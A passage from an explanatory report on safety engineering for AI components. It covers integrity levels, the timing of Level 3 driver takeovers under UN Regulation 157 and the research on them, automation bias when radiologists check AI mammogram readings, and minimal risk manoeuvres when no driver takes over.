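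The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with a much less critical case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. The function has level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow its suggestions. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show that the network complies with the existing rules.

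### What an integrity level means for a neural network

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that, for ordinary software, the standard marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. For example, it makes no recommendation about independent parallel redundancy for handling software errors at ASIL A and B, recommends it at C and highly recommends it at D.

Some of these methods provide little evidence about a neural network. Testers of ordinary software measure how much of the program their tests run, and stricter integrity levels require more thorough coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. One photograph of an empty road would achieve full coverage without showing whether the network can detect a car.

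Werling and colleagues read ISO/PAS 8800 as having no graded methods to fill this gap, so the integrity level of a camera channel mainly affects the conventional parts around the network. Programmers have to use that level's methods to develop the code that runs the network, and hardware engineers have to keep random failures within the level's limit, which is 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D. The level doesn't determine which images the team should collect or how often the trained network may miss a car.

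If a revised standard let BMW's example design use ASIL A for its three channels, the team would save work on the surrounding software. The permitted miss rate of each channel would stay the same, and the team would need as much training data and as many test drives as before.

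## How should control be handed from the system to a person?

A higher integrity level does not make a camera network miss fewer cars, so a Level 3 car also needs a way out of situations its AI elements cannot manage. One way is to hand control to the driver, who then becomes part of the chain of effects, between the system's alert and the brakes. Because the car keeps moving while the driver gets ready, designers have to plan a time budget for the handover.

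### From the alert to steady driving

A handover starts before the driver notices anything, because the system first has to recognise that it is approaching a limit. It then alerts the driver, who has to look up, take the wheel, understand the traffic, choose a response and steady the car. These invented figures describe a driver who is holding a phone at 130 km/h (36 m/s):

| Stage reached | Time since the alert | Distance since the alert |
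|---|---|---|
| The driver looks up | 1 s | 36 m |
| The driver has put the phone down and holds the wheel | 3 s | 108 m |
| The driver understands the scene and makes a first deliberate correction | 5 s | 181 m |
| The car is steady, and the driver can plan ahead | 10 s | 361 m |

The system's delays add to this. If a network takes two seconds to recognise roadworks, the car travels another 72 metres before the alert.

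Experimenters measure different parts of this sequence. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines take-over time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering angle exceeds 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. The time budget is the time the car would need to reach the system's limit at its present speed. The take-over time in the table is five seconds, so a budget of five seconds would leave the driver no time to use the controls. Liang and colleagues call the time left in the budget after the take-over time the "takeover buffer".

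### The timing rules in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. It covers their use on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation calls the system's request for the driver to take over a "transition demand" and distinguishes two kinds of event that require one.

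The system knows about a planned event in advance, for example the exit where the driver wants to leave the motorway. It must make the request early enough that the car could still stop before the exit if the driver did not respond. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. For these, the system must make the request as soon as it detects the event. The same steps then follow in both cases:

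1. The car displays a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both.
2. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning more intense and includes a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still has not taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

The system has to keep driving throughout. It may skip the ten-second wait only after a severe failure of the vehicle or the system.

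At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The regulation's normal limit for braking in a minimal risk manoeuvre is 4 m/s², so the distance from the request to a standstill is at least

*d* = 10*v* + *v*² / (2 × 4) = 361 + 163 = 524 metres

The car must therefore alert the driver more than half a kilometre before a planned exit. At 60 km/h, the same calculation gives 201 metres.

An unplanned event can be much closer. The sensors of a car approved for 130 km/h must detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. If it first recognised a closed lane 150 metres away and did not slow down, it would reach the closure just after the warning intensified. To stop in time, it would have to brake at about 4.3 m/s², and it would be stationary before the driver's ten seconds were over.

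The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, rather than leaving sudden obstacles to the driver. In the half-blocked lane, the driver of a car travelling at 60 km/h with the minimum detection range of 46 metres would have 2.8 seconds, so a handover cannot replace the three sensor channels. (A suitably equipped car may steer partly into the next lane to pass such an obstacle if it cannot make an ordinary lane change.) Handover is suitable only for limits that the system recognises early or can manage by itself until the driver is ready.

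### Alerts and driver monitoring

When the request starts, the car must also switch off any built-in screen the driver was using for something else. This stops a film on the dashboard but doesn't affect a phone or newspaper in the driver's hands.

Some designs give the driver more time. The simulator in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* let people recline and sleep. Before a handover, it raised the backrest, and a voice announced that the automation would end in 30 seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and became continuous for the last five. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 1.1 kilometres in those 30 seconds. A driver could sleep safely only if the system could predict every handover that far in advance or manage the situation alone until the driver was awake.

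The UN rules do not allow the driver to sleep, so the car has to monitor the driver. It must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must also detect at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it detects fewer, it warns the driver, and it requests a takeover after at most 15 seconds without a suitable reaction.

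These limits add up. A driver who falls asleep immediately after showing both signs could go unnoticed for 30 seconds. The warning could last 15 seconds and the request at least another ten, for a total of 55 seconds, or two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. A manufacturer can choose shorter intervals, but these would produce more false warnings for drivers who are sitting still and reading.

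Availability is a low standard, since a person absorbed in a novel also blinks and moves. The United Nations rules are stricter at the moment of handover. If the driver responds to the request only by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors. A driver may pass this check without yet having understood what they are looking at.

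### What the early experiments measured

Much of the evidence on take-over times comes from experiments between 2015 and 2018. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without time pressure. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system until it signalled them to take control. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated car travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h), and requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds.

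The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond. At that speed, a car travels about 60 metres during the fastest response and about 800 metres during the slowest. Reading made responses slower and more variable. Nothing forced the drivers to hurry, so the slowest times do not show that those drivers would have crashed in an emergency. However, they expected another request within 45 seconds, and a driver on a real motorway would expect requests far less often.

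Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies and found much shorter take-over times, averaging 2.96 seconds. Most of those studies concerned urgent situations. Drivers took longer when they had more time. For the most common time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, the average take-over times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. They warned against using the short time budgets from emergency experiments for routine handovers, because hurried drivers may swerve or brake harshly.

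Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 520 average take-over times. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. To find out what caused the differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

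| Change in conditions | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| A visual task without a handheld device | 0.29 s slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The last result rests on five or fewer studies, but it supports the UN requirement for a second kind of signal. The rule about screens does not address the effect of handheld devices, because the car can turn off its own display but cannot make the driver put down a phone. Older drivers were not consistently slower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that take-over times largely reflect how urgently drivers feel they must act, and that older drivers may compensate by driving more cautiously.

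### The slowest drivers decide the safety case

Under a ten-second rule, a safety case depends on the drivers who need longer than ten seconds, even though the average take-over time is 2.72 seconds. Take-over times are skewed, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual times could be much longer than the averages in the meta-analysis and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

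The share of drivers who need much longer than average to take over depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Suppose drivers need 3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, one in 4,300 drivers would need more than ten seconds, compared with one in 90 if the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed shape. An engineer who knows only the average and standard deviation could therefore misjudge this share by a factor of almost 50.

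Small experiments reveal little about this tail. Many of the studies in the meta-analysis had about 20 participants. If all 20 take over in time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To demonstrate a failure rate below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 successful handovers in a row from different drivers. Repeated trials with the same person are a poor substitute because drivers get faster with practice.

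Giving every driver more time also has drawbacks. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as the time budget grows beyond the take-over time, then get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. The studies in the review recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. One reported that older drivers preferred 45 seconds over 15, and another found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

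Liang and colleagues therefore favour adaptive budgets, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need in this situation and adds a buffer. In the studies they compared, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds. The drawback for a safety case is that the predictor is another AI element, and if trained on typical drivers, it would probably be least accurate for the unusually slow drivers who need the time most. A fixed minimum such as the ten-second rule limits the harm from such an error, provided the adaptive system can only add time.

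### Holding the wheel and driving well

A driver can take control quickly and still drive badly. In the *Highly automated driving* experiment, drivers had eight seconds to regain control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. A driver could push the button within a second without looking at the road.

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* emphasises that a takeover continues after the driver's first input, because the driver still has to resolve the situation that prompted the request. The paper cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing further to prevent a collision, although a measure of the time to first input would have recorded these cases as takeovers.

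Earlier research commonly gave distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given this long still understand the traffic around them poorly. They also found that researchers have no accepted measure of a good takeover. Some judge a takeover by the shortest time to a collision, but a driver can lengthen that time by braking abruptly, which may surprise the driver behind.

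Binghamton University's *History of head injury could affect your ability to use self-driving vehicles* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment in which drivers spent an hour in a simulator and sometimes had to take control from a Level 3 car. The researchers compared ice hockey players who had suffered concussions or repeated blows to the head with people of about the same age who played no high-contact sport. Each group had 17 people, according to the Austrian newspaper Krone.

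| | Ice hockey players | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Successful takeovers | 81% | 93% |
| Speed in taking control | Slower | Faster |
| Time they kept successful control afterwards | Shorter | Longer |
| Answers about what would happen next on the road | Worse | Better |

The players did no worse on ordinary cognitive tests and did not find the session more stressful. A short screening test might therefore miss the problem, and so would a camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are open.

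The groups were so small that a single driver who failed every time would lower a group's success rate by about six percentage points, so the 12-point difference is an uncertain estimate of the effect of head injuries. The comparison group is at least as important for the design of a handover, because its drivers had no history of head injuries and still failed in 7% of cases. In IEC 61508, the weakest integrity level, SIL 1, corresponds to failure in 1% to 10% of demands. The comparison group's failure rate would fall within that band, and the hockey players' 19% would fall outside it. This gives an idea of how much safety a designer could expect from a handover, although the standard does not grade people in this way.

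### What simulators cannot show

Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used driving simulators, where a slow response injures nobody. Participants also know that the experiment is about automated driving and that a takeover request will probably come soon. An owner whose car has driven without trouble for six months may be much less prepared. A one-hour session can't reproduce that experience, and it would be unethical to test a tired driver's response to real danger at 130 km/h.

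Zhang and colleagues found that average takeover times did not differ significantly in more realistic simulators. This suggests that differences in screens and moving platforms may matter little, but comparing simulators cannot show the effect of anything they all leave out. Liang and colleagues report that times from real cars can differ substantially from simulator results. They also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average. That is faster than most simulator results, though some of the drivers may have been test drivers who were ready to intervene.

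Simulated cars also tend to give as much warning as they are programmed to give. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* measured how much warning real cars gave. In situations that took two cars out of their lanes, one requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both figures are shorter than the fastest average take-over time in the meta-analysis, so the systems detected their limits too late for a driver to keep the car in its lane.

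Approved Level 3 cars could supply better evidence. The UN regulation requires them to have a recorder that logs every takeover request, its cause and when the system switches off. The times need to be accurate only to within a second, which is too coarse for comparing alarm sounds but good enough for counting drivers who needed more than ten seconds. The recorder does not have to log where the driver was looking, so the data would be more useful for measuring how quickly drivers take over than how well they do it.

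### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigator, describes how redundancy and handover failed together.

Ice crystals blocked the aircraft's three speed probes at almost the same time, so their readings no longer agreed. The autopilot could not determine which reading was correct, so it disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The captain had left for a rest break a few minutes earlier, and two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and near a storm, without a reliable speed reading.

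The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Correct readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, then stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

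The crew took the controls within seconds, which would count as a fast response in a study of take-over times. They also had far more time to respond than a driver has in any car. But they did not understand the situation, and the fault that ended automatic flight had also removed the information they needed to understand it. The investigators noted that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

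A car can hand over under similar conditions. Heavy spray that blinds the camera also makes it hard for the driver to see, and the driver has not been watching the road. The United Nations rules address part of this by requiring the system to operate the wipers, demister and lights so that the driver can take over at any time. Designers can do more by having the system request the handover when rain begins, as BMW's does, while the view is still good and the sensors still work. The system must then reliably detect that it is approaching its limit, because if it waits until its channels disagree, it will hand over in the middle of the failure.

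### Can a handover carry a safety load?

Designers who rely on handover limit it strictly. The system deals with sudden obstacles by itself, operates only on suitable roads, checks that the driver is available and keeps control for at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it stops the car. On this view, a Level 3 car hands over only tasks a person can reasonably do, and a driver who is slow to respond causes an inconvenient stop instead of a crash.

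Critics doubt that people can do even this much, and some would skip Level 3. Vipul Lugade, one of the Binghamton researchers, questions whether people will be "able to resume driving after long periods of disengagement". *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites Butmee and colleagues and Pipkorn and colleagues, who found that drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in some situations. These researchers recommended stopping the car automatically without asking the driver. A car that can always stop itself safely no longer needs a driver as its fallback, so it is a Level 4 car.

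A calculation with invented figures indicates how much safety depends on the driver. If a car requests a handover once every ten hours and drivers fail in 7% of cases, like the Binghamton comparison group, a handover fails about once every 143 hours. Human drivers in the earlier example caused 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. For the car to stay within that rate, at most one failed handover in 700,000 could end in a death, even if nothing else ever went wrong. Better drivers would help only a little, since at a failure rate of 0.7% the limit would still be one in 70,000.

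The automatic fallback therefore has to provide most of the safety. The critics are right that designers cannot treat the driver as highly reliable, but this does not rule out Level 3. A handover still spares the occupants many unnecessary stops on a motorway, each of which carries some risk. The evidence supports using handover to reduce how often the car needs its fallback, perhaps by a factor of ten, but not relying on the driver to prevent a crash.

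### Level 3 cars in 2026

Two carmakers that brought Level 3 to the road are now withdrawing it. According to a 2026 S&P Global analysis, BMW is dropping Personal Pilot L3, the system behind the running example, from this year's updated 7 Series. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable, though the company would return to it if a viable business model emerged. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to remove its Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its planned AutoDrive system in 2025, citing high cost, complex validation and limited customer interest.

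The German systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways and at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h. The UN regulation now permits 130 km/h, but each country must first adopt the rules into national law, and S&P Global names Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have. Customers also disliked how often the systems switched off and handed the driving back to them.

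None of the reported reasons is a crash or a failed handover, so the withdrawals do not prove the critics right about safety. They are still connected with the handover problem. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, so it has a strong reason to restrict the system to conditions it can manage. As those conditions get narrower, the car has to hand over more often and the customer gets less for the money.

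Carmakers are moving instead to advanced Level 2 systems, often called Level 2+, which allow hands-free driving in some markets. BMW's new motorway assistant works at up to 130 km/h and costs far less than its Level 3 system did. The driver remains responsible under the United Nations rules for driver control assistance. The system therefore doesn't need to bring back a driver who is reading, but it again relies on the driver to notice its errors.

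Carmakers in China and North America still plan to introduce Level 3 systems. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better computers to make later systems more viable, though it forecasts much faster growth for Level 2+. The approval rules may also change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems.

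## Is a person who checks the AI's output an independent safeguard?

A driver who takes over on request acts only after the system has recognised its own limit. In other systems a person works beside the AI and checks every result, as a radiologist does when reading a scan that an AI has also read. The person then has to notice the AI's mistakes, even when the AI doesn't detect them. People often rely too much on automated answers and discount evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

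Breast cancer screening provides unusually good evidence on this kind of checking. Screening programmes used two human readers long before AI, and researchers in Sweden have compared that practice with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women.

### Two radiologists, one image

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. They clear the woman or recall her for further tests, and difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading.

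The two radiologists are not always independent. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second reader normally sees the first reader's verdict. An experiment by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), suggests that this can affect the second reader's accuracy. Participants were less accurate when they received wrong advice, whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

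### Where the AI enters the reading

A programme can add an AI in several ways, which differ mainly in what the radiologist knows before judging. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three of the designs below. The separate reader and the filter come from trials in Sweden.

| Design | When the radiologist sees the AI's answer | What can happen to a cancer the AI misses |
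|---|---|---|
| Separate reader | Not before making a judgement | The radiologist judges the image as if there were no AI |
| Marks shown afterwards | After a first judgement | The radiologist may find the cancer, then dismiss it because the AI has not marked it |
| Marks shown from the start | While reading | The radiologist may search the unmarked areas less carefully |
| Filter | Depends on the programme | Fewer radiologists look at the image |
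| AI selects what to review | Before reading, and only for the AI's candidates | No radiologist looks for it |

When the AI is used as a filter, its score decides whether one or two radiologists read the image, so a low score for a woman with cancer removes one of the people who might have found it. If each radiologist missed 20% of such cancers, independently of the other, removing one would raise the share missed from 4% to 20%. If the remaining radiologist knows that the score was low, the AI's error can also affect their judgement.

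### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial, called MASAI, combined a filter with marks on the image. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe its design. Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned each woman's examination to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. In the AI group, the steps were:

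1. The AI gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were to switch these marks on only after reading the image.
4. The radiologists made the final decision. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

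Hernström and colleagues reported the results for cancers detected at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the absolute numbers of interval cancers.

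| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

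AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. It does show that AI-supported reading was not worse on this measure by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed during the follow-up period after screening, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed in that period without AI. Finding them early may still help, since many were small and invasive. Some might never have caused harm, though Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue.

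The trial intentionally let the AI influence the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues wanted the visible scores to introduce a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more suspicious of high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The radiologists still rejected many of the AI's warnings. Even in the top 1% of risk scores, they recalled only 38.9% of the women, overruling the AI in about 400 of 655 cases.

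AI-supported reading may have been worse at finding invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. It found 31, compared with 40 under standard reading, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the AI gives these cancers lower scores, but an earlier study did not support that explanation.

### How much a second reader adds

Suppose an AI and a radiologist each miss 10% of 1,000 cancers. A cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the radiologist misses 10 of the 100 cancers that the AI missed, so together they miss 1% of the total. If the radiologist instead misses 50 of those 100, together they miss 5%.

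The radiologist's overall miss rate is 10% in both cases. In the second case, the radiologist misses 50 of the 100 cancers the AI missed and 50 of the 900 it caught. Testing the AI and the radiologist separately would therefore give the same results in both cases, although together they miss five times as many cancers in the second.

Some of this dependence arises even when neither reader sees the other's answer, because some cancers are hard for both to detect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the AI version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers.

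Applying those shares to the 262 detected cancers and 93 interval cancers in MASAI's standard group gives a rough check. The radiologists missed 26% of these cancers, and the AI would have failed to give 24% the top score. If the errors were independent, they would overlap in about 6% of cancers, but these figures give 14%. Some of the overlap is cancers that were not yet visible at screening, which no second reader could have caught.

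### What happens when the AI is wrong

Seeing the AI's answer can make the radiologist's errors overlap further with the AI's. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly wrong suggestions affect radiologists. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. It was right for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

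| Experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 radiologists) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These numbers do not show that radiologists miss half or more of the cancers an AI misses, because a wrong BI-RADS category is not always a missed cancer and some of the false suggestions were too high rather than too low. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. The researchers chose the errors themselves and made them far more common than would be acceptable in a screening programme.

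*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, July 2026), a British study, avoids several of these problems because it used a commercial AI's real errors and measured the same readers with and without the AI. Ten readers from the National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided and again with the AI six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with it.

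In the earlier calculation, the AI misses 10% of cancers. If the reader finds 71% of those, 2.9% of all cancers go undetected, and if the reader finds 39%, 6.1% do. Seeing the AI's output would therefore more than double the number of undetected cancers.

The readers handled the AI's false alarms better. Among 14 healthy cases in which the AI had marked something, the median share they correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. This may be because a false mark gives the reader something specific to inspect and reject, whereas nothing draws attention to a cancer the AI missed. Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would have made them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. The AI round always came second, so the study cannot fully separate the two effects.

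Eye-tracking gave some support to the first explanation. When readers examined cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a small difference. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found a related pattern in another group of radiologists. With AI support, they looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Looking less at the rest of the breast can save time when the AI marks the right area, but it can cause a reader to miss a cancer when the AI doesn't.

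Experience helps, but how much depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. When the AI marked a harmless structure, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. That study concerned false alarms. The British readers were also experienced, but they still missed more of the cancers the AI had left unmarked.

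### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's wrong answer can sway radiologists even when they have recorded their own judgement first. Pesapane and colleagues tested this with six radiologists and 200 mammograms, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports. They secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36.1% of the altered cases when they saw the AI's answer first, and changed to the wrong answer in 33.9% when they saw it after their own reading.

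The order therefore made little difference. The true difference may be even smaller than the two figures suggest, because a radiologist who sees the AI's wrong answer first and agrees with it might have made the same mistake without it. The study had only six readers, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit.

Adding heatmaps that highlighted the areas behind the AI's recommendation roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. But the radiologists had already read the images twice before the heatmap session, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A heatmap is also likely to help more with a false alarm, which the reader can check against the image, than with a cancer the AI did not detect.

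*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the same order in pathology. Specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold, correcting 29 wrong judgements and abandoning 38 correct ones. The paper reports those 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, which is not comparable with the 34% in the mammography experiment because the 560 assessments include those where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make switches from correct to wrong more frequent, though it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

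Recording a radiologist's first judgement preserves independence only if the programme uses that judgement. If the radiologist can replace it after seeing the AI's answer, a cancer they initially spotted can still be missed. A stricter rule would send every case the radiologist initially wanted to recall to a consensus meeting, even if they later changed their mind. This would protect more correct first judgements but require more meetings and might lead to more needless recalls.

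Hiding the AI's answer from the human readers is a stronger measure. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had cleared it. The lack of an AI flag therefore could not influence the first two judgements, although the meeting could still dismiss a cancer that only the AI had found. The researchers also examined replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI. For AI whose marks readers can see, the British researchers favour setting the threshold so that the AI misses fewer cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

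AuntMinnie reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD comparison, one radiologist and an AI reading independently performed as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives overall. Independent reading can therefore perform well on average. However, the radiologist reads without the help of the AI's marks, and the arrangement saves less work than MASAI's filter if two radiologists still read every image.

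Other proposals would change how the reader treats the AI's answer. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing the AI's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence scores are a doubtful safeguard by themselves, since a network can give a wrong answer a high confidence score.

### Better results, weaker check

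The MASAI results and the experiments with wrong suggestions can both be right. Take 1,000 cancers again, of which the AI misses 100. The detection rates for those 100 come from the British study, and the other figures are invented:

| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found among the 100 cancers the AI misses | 71 | 39 |
| Found among the 900 cancers the AI detects | 729 | 855 |
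| Found in total | 800 | 894 |
| Missed in total | 200 | 106 |

The AI nearly halves the number of missed cancers, even though the radiologist catches far fewer of its errors. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the AI should look mainly at the totals. An engineer who wants to count the radiologist as a separate layer of protection needs the first row, measured while the radiologist can see the AI's output.

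If the AI gets worse but the detection rates in the first row stay the same, and a radiologist alone would still miss 200 cancers, the radiologist would do better without the AI once it misses more than about 27% of cancers. Paola Clauser, a radiologist quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images that represents its own patients.

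Such a test measures the AI's errors but not how many of them the radiologist catches. Ordinary screening provides little evidence on that because cancers the AI misses are rare. If the AI misses 10% of cancers, MASAI's AI group would contain only about 42 such cases. If the radiologists caught half of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would run from roughly 35% to 65%.

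## What must the system do when nobody takes over?

People who check an AI's output miss some of its mistakes, and drivers sometimes don't respond to a takeover request. An automated car therefore needs a minimal risk manoeuvre that it can complete without human help. The manoeuvre normally ends with the car stationary, which can also be dangerous. The failure that makes the manoeuvre necessary may also have disabled some of the parts that carry it out.

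### What starts the manoeuvre and how it ends

An unanswered takeover request is one of several triggers. A British working paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also lists collisions, faults, departures from the operational design domain and remote commands that end automated driving. The car may be working perfectly if the driver has fainted, but if a sensor has failed, the car has to stop without it, so designers cannot assume the car has the same abilities in both cases.

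The UN's new rules on automated driving use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the state the car ends in. They don't specify how the car reaches that state or where it stops. Under proposed guidance, outlined in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should come to a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights. The examples given range from stopping in the lane or on the shoulder to leaving the motorway or driving to the nearest parking space.

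### In the lane or on the shoulder?

Stopping in the lane is the simpler manoeuvre. The car has to stay between the lane markings and avoid whatever is ahead, but it doesn't need a gap in the traffic beside it. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 130 km/h (36 m/s) stops in nine seconds, after 163 metres.

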